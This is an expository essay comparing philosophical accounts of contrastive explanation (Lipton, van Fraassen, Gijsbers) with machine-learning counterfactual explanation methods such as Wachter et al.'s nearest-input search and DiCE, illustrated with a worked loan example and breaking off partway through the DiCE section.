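# Contrastive explanation in philosophy and in machine-learning explanation tools

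## What contrastive and counterfactual explanations are

A contrastive explanation answers a question like "why this rather than that?". Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan usually has an alternative in mind, such as being approved, or the approval a colleague got last week, and a good answer addresses that alternative. Philosophers of science have studied such questions for decades and have proposed conditions that an answer must meet. More recently, computer scientists have built tools to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, and some of these tools have "contrastive" in their names. They typically return a changed input that would have led to a different output, such as the same loan application with a higher income, which the model would have approved. This may not be a contrastive explanation in the philosophers' sense, and an applicant who takes it as the reason for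 her refusal may be inferring more than the software computed.

### Fact and foil

The usual terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact (the outcome to be explained) and Q is the foil (the alternative the questioner contrasts it with). The contrast class is the set of alternatives from which the foil comes.

The choice of foil can change which causes explain an event. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant may explain by the drought and a member of the World Health Organization by the government's failure to stock enough food. The two need not disagree, because the drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries.

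People often leave the foil unsaid. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophy and social science for builders of explanation software, uses the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil could be Elizabeth leaving the door closed, Elizabeth opening the window, or Michael opening the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have explained that equally well.

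A foil can also be something that did happen, but in a different case. Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish asking why an object has one property rather than another from asking why one object has a property while a second object has a different one. The first is an alternative question, "why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen. The second is a congruent question, "why P here but Q there?", where both happened. Some definitions cover only alternative questions. For example, *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), a paper in formal logic, uses the word "foil" only for an event that did not occur.

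### A lender, Ana and Ben

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. It receives the input as a list of features, the properties it takes into account. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a classifier as a function that assigns exactly one class to every possible combination of feature values, and an instance as one such combination together with its class.

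Suppose a lender's classifier has two features, income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and subtracts debt from income to get a score. A score of 30 or more means approval, a score of at least 25 but below 30 means human review, and a score below 25 means refusal.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 20 | 20 | Refused |
| Ben | 55 | 20 | 35 | Approved |

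Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her application rather than sending it to review. Her score was 20 and review starts at 25, so with the same debt she would have needed an income of 45. If she asks why the lender refused her application rather than approving it, approval starts at 30, so she would have needed an income of 50.

The foil affects which reason explains the decision, as well as the number. A score below 30 explains why Ana wasn't approved, but not why she was refused rather than sent to review, since everyone whose application goes to review also scores below 30. Only a score below 25 separates those two outcomes. If she just asks "why did you refuse me?", a program that looks for the smallest rise in income that changes the decision will stop at 45. That income would get her file reviewed by a human, but she presumably wanted the money.

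Now suppose that Ana knows Ben, and asks why the lender refused her but approved him. Debt drops out of the answer. It certainly contributed to her refusal: with no debt at all she would have scored 40 and got the loan. But Ben owes the same 20, so debt cannot account for the difference between them, and what remains is that he earns 55 and she earns 40. Lipton has a medical case with the same structure. Smith contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill if only Smith had syphilis, and fails to explain it if Jones had it too. (Lipton's difference condition, which requires a cause of the fact with no counterpart on the foil's side, generalises the point.)

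Logicians have recently studied such questions. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) give the typical case of two people with similar backgrounds but different credit-risk levels. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) divides the answer into a part that holds for both individuals and a part that holds only for the one with the property being explained. Ana and Ben's debt of 20 would go into the common part.

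The answer about Ben doesn't show what Ana should aim for. He cleared the line by 5, so she would need to earn 50, not his 55. The answer also depends on which applicant she compares herself with. If she had picked one who earned 40 and owed 10, debt alone would have explained the different outcomes, even though her own application was the same.

### Counterfactuals, causal models and interventions

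A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been true if something had been different, such as "if Ana had earned 50, the lender would have approved her". Judging whether it is true requires deciding what else changes with her income and what stays the same. One standard way to decide this is to use a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes.

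The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and where the knob is set. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether there is meat on the grill. With the knob on high and everything else in place, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done.

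An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other equations alone. To intervene on the flame, we replace the equation that normally determines it with the value "low". Solving the remaining equations then gives rare meat, so the counterfactual "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true. The gas level stays high, because changes run forward from the flame to the meat and never back to the knob. This direction makes the equations causal rather than just a record of which values go together.

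The lender's formula can serve as a small causal model in which income and debt determine the score, and the score determines the decision. It has no equations for the causes of Ana's income and debt.

### "Because" and "if"

In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model would have given a different output. It naturally takes the form "it would be B if ...". A contrastive explanation takes the form "A and not B because ...". *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, matches contrastive explanations to the question "why x and not y?" and counterfactual explanations to "what if?".

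Stepin's doctoral thesis, *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reprints an earlier survey, written with three co-authors, that draws a similar distinction. A contrastive explanation points to the difference between the actual decision and a hypothetical one, while a counterfactual explanation specifies the minimal changes to the input that would produce the hypothetical decision. The survey takes an example from the psychologists McGill and Klein. One can ask what made the difference between an employee who failed and the employees who did not, or whether she would have failed had she not been a woman. Only the second question involves imagining a change to her and working out the consequences.

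The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion because some writers also use it for the foil. In Miller's account, the foil is a hypothetical outcome, such as Ana's approval. The counterfactual used to judge causes is a hypothetical situation in which the cause is absent, such as Ana having no debt.

Researchers have complained for years about the confusion between contrastive and counterfactual explanations. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that people often conflate the two, and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) states that they are not synonymous. The confusion persists in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025), which opens a subsection on counterfactual explanations by defining a contrastive explanation as the minimal changes that would alter the model's decision. Geibinger and colleagues observe that logicians use "contrastive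 explanation", "counterfactual explanation" and "necessary reason" for answers to the same question, which is what minimal changes to an instance would result in a different decision.

The tools show the same pattern. The Alan Turing Institute files one of them, the Contrastive Explanation Method, under "Counterfactual". Its catalogue entry, *Contrastive Explanation Method*, describes the method's use on a refused loan application, where the explanation shows that £5,000 more in annual income would change the decision to approval. Programmers can get a ready-made version, still under the contrastive name, through Seldon's documentation page *CEM*.

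The habit has carried over to language models. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, explain a model's reply by searching for a slightly altered prompt that gets a different reply. In one example, a prompt about right-wing conservatism got the reply that political trends are complex. The explanation gives a counterfactual as the reason, saying that the model replied this way because, if the prompt had mentioned only conservatism, the reply would have been the opposite.

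There is a reasonable case that this is merely loose wording. A changed input with a different output always supplies a foil, the new output, and Stepin calls counterfactual explanations inherently contrastive for that reason. It seems easy to get from "you would have got the loan with an income of 50" to "you were refused because you earn only 40". Even Lipton gives the view some support. He suggests that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we are often interested only in Smith and in what would have been different had he stayed healthy, and that Jones stands in for this possible Smith, whom we cannot observe.

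But inferring the reason for a contrast from a changed input can go wrong. Ana would have got the loan with an income of 50, with a debt of 10, or with an income of 45 and a debt of 15. All three statements are true, but each describes an applicant who does not exist, so Ana still has to work out what in her actual application made the difference. A contrastive answer has to cite something that is actually true. The gap is clearer in the question about Ben, because both applicants are real. A search on Ana's file alone could return "reduce your debt to 10" as readily as "raise your income to 50", although debt is irrelevant to the comparison with Ben. The dispute is therefore about how reliable such inferences are, and even in cases as simple as Ana's, that depends on which question she asked.

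Counterfactual explanations are still useful in their own right. Ana may care more about what to change than about why she failed, and a changed input can suggest an action that could get her a different decision (researchers call this recourse). Such explanations also matter in law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must tell the person it has scored. According to its press release, the Court held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

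### Fidelity to theory and faithfulness to the model

A tool's output has fidelity to theory if it meets the conditions of the philosophical account that the tool invokes, and faithfulness to the model if it correctly reports what the model computes. Machine-learning researchers often use "fidelity" alone to mean faithfulness, which can cause confusion because an explanation can have either property without the other.

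Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her but approved Ben because he has been in his job for longer. This explanation cites a difference between the two applicants, so it has the right form for a contrastive answer, but it is false because the classifier has no feature for length of employment. Now suppose the lender shows her only the subtraction, 40 minus 20 makes 20. This explanation is faithful but contains no foil.

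Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, raise worries of both sorts. They argue that machine learning has "re-purposed" the term "explanation", which already had a fairly definite meaning in philosophy, law and the social sciences. They add that most work on explaining models produces simplified approximations of them, which can be reliable near one case and misleading elsewhere. For example, a straight-line approximation of the lender's decisions might count every extra thousand euros of income as the same small step towards approval. In the real classifier, most such increases change nothing, and the decision changes only when the score reaches 25 or 30.

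Another possibility is what Miller calls justification, which says why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made. "People with little left over after their debts tend to default" might justify refusing Ana, and would do so equally well if the lender had decided by tossing a coin.

A changed input has an advantage over an approximation in faithfulness, because anyone with access to the model can check it. For example, they can enter an income of 50 and a debt of 20 and see whether the classifier approves. If it does, the counterfactual is true of the model, but the change may not identify what made the difference between the fact and the foil.

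## What philosophers require of an answer to "why this rather than that?"

Philosophers of science began to treat contrast as central to explanation around 1980. They agree fairly well about what goes wrong when an answer ignores the foil, but less about what a good answer must cite. Some deny that every explanation involves a contrast.

### Van Fraassen's three-part question

Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells an early and much-repeated example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that is where the money is". This is a good explanation of why he robs banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life.

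In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) argues that the words of a why-question usually leave the question incomplete, and that the context has to supply the rest. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "apple" wants to know why Adam didn't choose another fruit, while someone who stresses "eat" may want to know why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question.

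He then specifies what the context must supply by defining a why-question Q as three things, written Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the proposition that the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. When Ana asks why the lender refused her, P is "the lender refused Ana", and X might contain refusal, review and approval, or only refusal and approval.

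Two people can agree on the fact and the foil and still want different answers, because they may have different relevance relations in mind. In van Fraassen's example, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This sounds impudent, since the father presumably wanted to hear something like "because we are expecting company". But if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears that he has caused a short circuit, the same reply answers his question. The foil is a dark porch in both cases, so the difference must lie in R. Ana could likewise be asking how the classifier reached its decision or why the lender uses such a rule.

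A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true exactly when P and A are true and every other member of X is false. A must also bear the relevance relation R to P and X, or the sentence doesn't count as a direct answer. Van Fraassen thinks that "because" only signals this relevance.

A why-question can therefore rest on a mistake. If the lender had sent Ana's application to review, her question would need to be corrected, not answered. Van Fraassen adds that for a question to arise in a given context, the participants' shared background knowledge must imply that P is true and the other members of X are false, and it must not rule out every relevant reason. A question can meet this test and still have no true answer, since all the candidate reasons may be false without the participants knowing it.

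His version of the paresis case shows how the answer depends on X. A mother asks why her eldest son has paresis. If she is comparing him with her other sons, the answer is his untreated syphilis. If she is comparing him with the other members of his country club, and the conversation has just established that they all have a history of untreated syphilis too, there is no answer.

Van Fraassen says that a good answer must favour P over the other members of the contrast class X, but he finds it hard to say what favouring is. He considers a proposal by Bengt Hansson, whose unpublished work he credits with the idea of contrast classes, that A is a good answer if P is more probable given A than the members of X are on average. Suppose that someone with a cold takes vitamin C and recovers, as nearly everyone with a cold does. Given the vitamin, the probability of recovery is close to 1 and the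 probability of no recovery is close to 0, so the average is about 0.5. Taking the vitamin therefore counts as a good answer even if it has no effect on colds, and a falling barometer likewise counts as a good explanation of a storm.

Critics have concentrated on R, the relevance relation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen has no adequate way to restrict which relevance relations are allowed. Without a restriction, R could relate people's star signs to their loan decisions, and "because you are a Scorpio" would be a direct answer to Ana. Van Fraassen accepts something like this, and allows even witches' spells as relevant at this stage, because the evaluation of answers comes later and draws on accepted science. His reply depends heavily on that evaluation, which is the part he found difficult.

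*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the wider view that context selects both the relevance relation and the contrast. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) objects that philosophers who stressed the listener's needs, including van Fraassen, left their proposals informal, and it offers a formal model of the conversation. That criticism seems a little harsh on van Fraassen, whose definitions are precise. But he leaves the choice of relevance relation to the context, and a programmer would need to know how to make it.

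### Lipton's difference condition

Vitamin C and the barometer fail as explanations because neither caused the outcome. Lipton therefore asks which of a fact's causes explain it relative to a given foil, and he first considers two accounts that he rejects.

According to the exclusion model, we explain why P happened rather than Q by explaining why P happened and adding that P ruled out Q. This can't be right for Smith and Jones, since Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it too. The model also fails when the fact does rule out the foil. Suppose Johnson wins a race held at high altitude, where he runs especially well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams also runs especially well at high altitude. On the exclusion model, anything that explained why Johnson won rather than one rival would explain why he won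 rather than any of the others.

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones. To answer "why P rather than Q?", he requires a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain the choice, because he had good friends in both places.

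Lewis's test gives the right result for the race, but Lipton points out that it also accepts causes that don't explain the contrast. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. Monash's invitation still would not have caused him to go to Oxford, so it passes the test, although it no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lewis could apply the test to kinds of cause instead of individual causes, so that all invitations count as the same kind. But the test would then reject some good explanations. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, an invitation would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford, so Monash's invitation fails the test even when only Monash invited him.

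Lipton's alternative is the difference condition. An answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to name something that helped to cause P and that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

For Smith and Jones, P is "Smith has paresis" and Q is "Jones has paresis", so not-Q is the actual situation, in which Jones does not have paresis. We start with a cause of P, Smith's syphilis, and check Jones's medical history for the corresponding event, syphilis in Jones. If Jones also had syphilis, we have to look for another cause of P. The table compares this procedure with Lewis's test.

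| Situation | Proposed reason | Lewis's test | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Monash invited Lewis | Monash's invitation | Accepts | Accepts |
| Monash and Oxford both invited him | Monash's invitation | Accepts | Rejects |
| Only Smith had syphilis | Smith's syphilis | Accepts | Accepts |
| Smith and Jones both had syphilis | Smith's syphilis | Accepts | Rejects |

Lipton models the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. We use Mill's method to infer causes from effects, and the difference condition to select among causes when explaining an effect. In both, we compare things that actually happened, so we don't need to imagine a different history for Jones.

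Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer whose history we could search for a corresponding rise in temperature. Explaining why a particle swerved in a field rather than going straight raises the same difficulty. Ana's question about Ben fits the condition well, but her question about why the lender refused her rather than approving her seems closer to the thermometer case, because it concerns a single application and an approval that never happened. Explanation tools usually start from a single input, so anyone who wants them to meet Lipton's condition has to extend the condition first.

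Lipton leaves other questions open. He doesn't define which event "corresponds" to the cause, and not just any absence will do. Cambridge also failed to invite Lewis, but that has nothing to do with why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. He doesn't decide whether the missing event must be one that would have caused the foil. He also doesn't say what to do when there are several differences, especially when some made the outcome more likely and others made it less likely. Suppose the lender also approves Carla, who earns 65 and owes 30, for a score of 35. Her income and debt are both higher than Ana's, but Carla's larger debt counted against her. An explanation that lists every difference would include the debt anyway.

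### What a foil does for the asker

Lipton argues that people use foils because "why P?" is often a question about how the past would have been different if P had not happened, and that question is usually too vague to answer. Johnson, for example, could have lost the race in countless ways. A foil narrows down the alternative, for instance to his losing to Christie. It also holds fixed the part of the past that the fact and the foil have in common. Lipton calls these two effects focusing and fixing.

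Ana's application shows both. If the lender had not refused her, she might have earned 45 or owed only 15, among other possibilities. Naming approval as the foil narrows the question, because her score would then have to be at least 30 and not just 25. Naming Ben as well fixes her debt at 20, the same as his, and leaves only her income to vary. Ana doesn't need to know what Ben owes because, as Lipton notes, the question fixes every similarity between the two cases, including those the asker hasn't discovered.

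A foil also helps when someone wants to repair something. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke, and a complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. Many causes in the derivation are also causes of the car's normal running, so removing one might just stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the fault.

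### Kinds of contrast

Van Bouwel and Weber's classification includes alternative questions about one object, congruent questions about two, and questions about one object at two times. Ana would be asking the last kind if the lender had approved her last year and refused her this year. The kind of contrast can greatly change the answer. In Kareem Khalifa's example, explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

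In his doctoral thesis, *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) argues that these are not all varieties of one thing, with a fact, a foil and a difference between them. He argues that philosophers have misread the Smith and Jones case by assuming that they are. The usual reading takes Smith's paresis as the fact and Jones's as the foil. Gijsbers thinks the question contains two requests, one to explain why Smith got paresis rather than not getting it, and one to explain why Jones did not get it rather than getting it.

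He calls this a contrast of parallels and gives three conditions for it. The requests must have contrast classes of the same form, here "X gets paresis" and "X does not get paresis". A different member must have come true in each case. The same generalisation must be able to explain both cases, here one that links paresis to untreated syphilis. The answer then applies the generalisation once to Smith and once to Jones.

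Gijsbers compares this with the question "Why did Jones, rather than Smith, win first prize in the essay competition?" That question also names two people, but a single application of the rule "whoever writes the best essay wins" answers it. Only one of them could win, so explaining why Jones did also explains why Smith did not. Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, however, so explaining one man's health does not explain the other's.

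On this view, the members of a contrast class must always exclude one another. To ask why Adam ate the apple rather than wearing a red sweater, we would have to suppose that he couldn't do both. Petri Ylikoski reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He says that in the supposed counterexamples we are really explaining why x is A rather than being B like y. The foil is then a different state of x, and y serves only as a model for that state. This is close to Lipton's own suggestion that Jones stands in for a healthy Smith.

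*Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022), a short blog post, argues for giving priority to the single-case contrast. Suppose my friend bought a house and I did not, and she has black shoes while mine are red. The difference in shoes doesn't explain the difference in outcome, because she would still have bought the house if her shoes had been red. A difference between two actual cases is explanatory only if changing it would have changed the outcome. Comparing cases is still a good way to find candidate causes. Lipton can partly answer this argument, because his condition requires a cause of the fact, and her black shoes did not cause the purchase. But to show that they didn't, we would probably rely on the same sort of counterfactual.

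Gijsbers's reading has a drawback, which Ana's question about Ben illustrates. The question satisfies his three conditions, with the lender's rule as the shared generalisation. One explanation would be that Ana's income of 40 less her debt of 20 falls short of 30, and the other that Ben's income of 55 less his debt of 20 does not. Both are correct and both mention debt. Ana would still have to compare them to discover that debt makes no difference between her and Ben. An answer that met the difference condition would have shown her this directly.

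### Which comparisons make sense

Van Fraassen's definition allows any set of propositions that includes the topic to be a contrast class, so it doesn't by itself exclude Adam's red sweater. Eric Barnes also requires the fact and foil to be outcomes of one type of causal process. Eating an apple and eating a pear could both result from Adam's choice of fruit, but we would have to invent a story in which the same process leads to either an apple or a sweater.

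Ana and Ben pass this test easily because the same classifier scored both. If a bank manager had approved Ben instead of the classifier, the comparison would be much less clear. Ben's income would still be higher than Ana's, but we couldn't assume that this mattered to the manager. The sensible answer to "why me and not him?" might then be that the two cases were decided by different procedures. Gijsbers similarly requires a shared generalisation for contrasts of parallels, though this requirement concerns what we can use to explain the outcomes, not how they came about.

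Gijsbers also argues that the answer needs its own contrast, so a complete explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". For example, Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it because he was hungry rather than not hungry. If the question is why Adam rather than someone else ate it, the answer has to be that Adam rather than someone else was hungry. The words "because he was hungry" can express either answer, depending on which word the speaker stresses.

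He uses this to solve an old puzzle about irrelevant information. "This salt dissolved because it is hexed salt, and all hexed salt dissolves" is a bad explanation, although each part of it may be true. It suggests a contrast between hexed and ordinary salt, and ordinary salt dissolves just as well. But if a sorcerer's apprentice takes hexed salt from the wrong jar, believing it to be silicon dioxide, and wonders why it dissolves in water, "Because it is hexed salt" is a fine answer, since the contrast is with silicon dioxide. Gijsbers concludes that irrelevant information does harm only when it suggests an irrelevant contrast. If the lender told Ana, "We refused you because you are a tenant earning 40", she would naturally infer that a homeowner earning 40 might have done better. She would be wrong, because the classifier has no feature for housing.

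### Better and worse answers

An answer can pass all these tests and still be worse than another. Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski distinguish non-sensitivity, precision, factual accuracy, degree of integration and cognitive salience as five dimensions of explanatory power. They judge an explanation by the range and importance of the what-if questions it lets someone answer.

Non-sensitivity is how well the explanation holds up when background conditions change. "Ana's income is 40" explains why she was refused the loan only if her debt stays near 20, because with a debt of 10 the same income would have got her the loan. "Ana's score is 20" is less sensitive, since the lender refuses everyone with that score, whatever they earn and owe. Precision is how finely the explanation separates the fact from its alternatives, and integration is how well it connects with the rest of what we know. Cognitive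 salience is roughly how easily people can follow the explanation and reason with it.

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski stress that these dimensions often conflict. "You earn too little for what you owe" is easy to grasp, but Ana can't work out from it whether an income of 45 would bring approval or only a review. She could work that out from the thresholds, but including them would make the explanation longer. So even people who agree about fact, foil and cause may rank two answers differently, and there is no obvious way to weigh precision against ease of understanding.

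### Whether all explanation is contrastive

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel hold that every request for explanation has a foil, even if nobody mentions it. James Woodward agrees, and Khalifa describes himself as "a card-carrying explanatory contrastivist". Their main argument is that the questions about Sutton and Adam are ambiguous. If "why did Adam eat the apple?" has no definite answer until someone supplies a contrast, then we cannot explain the bare fact that he ate it.

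Their opponents try to build contrastive explanations out of ordinary ones. Dennis Temple and John Carroll hold that explaining "P rather than Q" is just explaining P and explaining not-Q. David-Hillel Ruben adds that the two must be relevant to each other, for instance because P's occurrence prevented Q. On these accounts, anyone who has explained why P rather than Q has also explained P.

Lipton has a good counterexample. He went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the case of someone who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting the hand in a fire would be even more painful.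 That might explain why he chose the knife rather than the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself.

Christopher Hitchcock's version of the view avoids this problem. He takes "why P rather than Q?" to mean "why P, given that either P or Q happened?" If we may assume that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference may be enough to answer the question. In his thesis, Gijsbers thought that this sort of repair conceded the point in dispute, because we could then assume something in answering a contrastive question that we could not assume in answering the plain one. By 2018 he had come to see it as a workable defence.

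The permission explains why some contrastive questions are easier than others. According to Gijsbers, a question with fact P and foil Q is no harder than one with fact P′ and foil Q′ exactly when P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. In the lender's case, let P and P′ both be refusal, let Q be approval, and let Q′ be any outcome other than refusal. Approval implies an outcome other than refusal, so by this rule "why refused rather than approved?" is the easier question. The fact that Ana's score was below 30 is enough to answer it, because we can ignore the possibility of review. To explain why the lender refused her rather than doing anything else, we need the fact that her score was below 25.

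Two other philosophers, Humphreys and Markwick, raise a different objection to contrastivism, using the example of a copper sample that burns green. They say that someone could want to know why the flame was green without wondering why it was green rather than red. Woodward's approach allows a quick reply, since it treats colour as a variable that could have taken other values. But Gijsbers imagines a questioner who wants to know why there is a green flame here and rejects every specific contrast suggested. A contrastivist can still say that the question is why there is a green flame here rather than not. Ruben calls that wording "a tedious pleonasm", which seems right, because a contrast between P and not-P excludes nothing.

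Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that the stubborn questioner is asking for everything that made a difference to the flame. This would be the full, non-contrastive explanation, and each contrastive explanation is a part of it. Nobody gives a full explanation in practice, because it would have to include the event's entire causal history. A complete answer to a contrastive question would be nearly as long. If his colleague Peter falls past his office window, the reasons why he is falling rather than safely inside include his jump from the roof, his distrust of doctors, the country's strict gun laws and the non-existence of benevolent angels. Since both sides must settle for partial answers, Gijsbers considers the remaining dispute merely verbal.

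This is persuasive for flames and falling colleagues. It applies less well to a classifier, where we can ignore what caused the input and ask only how the input led to the output. In that restricted sense, the full explanation of Ana's refusal is that the lender refuses any application where income minus debt is below 25, and hers came to 20. So a full explanation is sometimes available, although nobody could read one for a model with billions of parameters. Ana would still need a foil to pick out the part that answers her question.

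### Where the accounts agree

The accounts largely agree on four requirements for answering a contrastive question, but they interpret each of them differently.

1. There must be a specified foil, whether the asker states it or the context supplies it. Contrastivists think that this holds for every why-question, while Ruben, Humphreys and Markwick think that some have no foil.
2. The answer must cite a difference that favours the fact over the foil. Lipton looks for a cause with no counterpart in an actual history, Lewis asks what would have caused the foil, and Hitchcock works with probabilities.
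3. The answer must be relevant to the asker. Van Fraassen lets the context decide what counts as relevant, and his critics want limits on what it can choose.
4. The fact and the foil must be comparable. Barnes requires a common type of causal process. Gijsbers and Ylikoski also require that the foil exclude the fact, and Lipton does not.

There is therefore no single theory to implement. To answer Ana's question about Ben, a program that followed Lipton would report their incomes but not their debts. One that followed Gijsbers would give two explanations, both mentioning debt. One that followed van Fraassen would first have to find out what kind of reason Ana wanted.

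## What the explanation tools compute, step by step

A program that answers Ana's question needs a foil, something to serve as a cause, a list of what stays fixed, and a way to choose among correct answers. The philosophers left these points open. Five methods published between 2017 and 2019 settle them in different ways, and current software still includes at least some of these methods.

### The nearest changed input

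*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a way to give people useful information about automated decisions without describing the inner workings of the system. In its example, a lender tells someone that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000. The method searches only for the "if" part. The "because" part repeats the current values of the features that the search changed.

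Let f be the model, x the original input and y′ the output that the person would have preferred. The program looks for the changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the target output, and the second is the distance between the changed input and the original. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and the program keeps raising it until the output is close enough to the target. This process is similar to training a model, except that the program changes the input and keeps the model's internal weights fixed.

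Whoever runs the program supplies the target, so the method does accept a foil. For Ana, a target score of 25 would stand for review and 30 for approval. But many inputs reach any given target, and the distance d has to select among them. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's spread in the data, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = |change in income| / spread of income + |change in debt| / spread of debt

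They measure spread by the median absolute deviation. Suppose five past applicants earned 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances is 10. If the same applicants owed 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the spread of their debts would be 5.

Ana needs 10 more points to be approved. She could get them by either earning 10 more or owing 10 less. The table gives the distance for each change, first with these spreads and then with the spreads swapped.

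| Spread in the data | Cost of earning 10 more | Cost of owing 10 less | Explanation returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 10, debt 5 | 1 | 2 | Income |
| Income 5, debt 10 | 2 | 1 | Debt |

Ana and the classifier are the same in both rows. The lender's formula treats a thousand euros of income and a thousand euros of debt alike, so the choice between them depends only on how much other applicants vary in each. If the lender recalculated the spreads from another year's applications, Ana could get a different explanation of the same decision. In the second row, she would learn that she was refused "because" she owes 20, the same amount as Ben.

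The answer depends on how the program measures distance. If it squared the changes and ignored the spreads, either single change would give a distance of 100, while earning 5 more and owing 5 less would give only 50. Squaring favours many small changes. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up absolute changes, which favours a few larger ones, because people find a few changes easier to understand.

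Their experiment shows the same effect in a real model. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For one white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, using the unweighted squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the same network, student and target, using the recommended distance left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34.

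There were good reasons to prefer the second answer. The squared distance had produced impossible grade averages for other students, including −1.6 and 8.4, because grade averages cover a much smaller numerical range than exam scores, so even large changes to them added little to the distance. Dividing by the spread fixed that and made the changed inputs more realistic, but this is not the same as finding what made the difference.

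Wachter and colleagues present the weighting as a first choice, to be refined for the person and the task. In a footnote, they refer readers to Lipton, among others, on how to judge which explanations are relevant, and leave the question of suitable distances to future work. They also recommend offering several explanations, since the nearest one may involve something the person can't change.

In their example, the final explanations for the two black students all changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But they warn that an explanation that doesn't change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. Likewise, if the program returns a change in Ana's income, that is no evidence that her debt was irrelevant.

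The method uses no causal model of the world and treats the features as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that such explanations can help people check their files for mistakes. If someone at the bank mistyped Ana's income, correcting it wouldn't change her debt. The defence is weaker when the explanation is used as advice. If Ana needed a car loan to take a better-paid job, her income and debt would rise together, and she might still be refused despite the higher income.

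Researchers who attack image classifiers use nearly the same search to find changes that people can hardly see but that change the classifier's label. Wachter and colleagues count these attacks as counterfactuals. The nearest changed input can therefore be correct without containing anything a person would recognise as a reason. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the changed input must come from a "possible world" as well as a close one. Whether closeness here means what Lewis meant by it is a separate question.

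### Several answers at once

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, take up the suggestion of offering several explanations. Their program, DiCE, searches for a whole set of changed inputs together and makes this quantity as small as possible:

average penalty for missing the target + λ₁ · average distance from the original − λ₂ · diversity of the set

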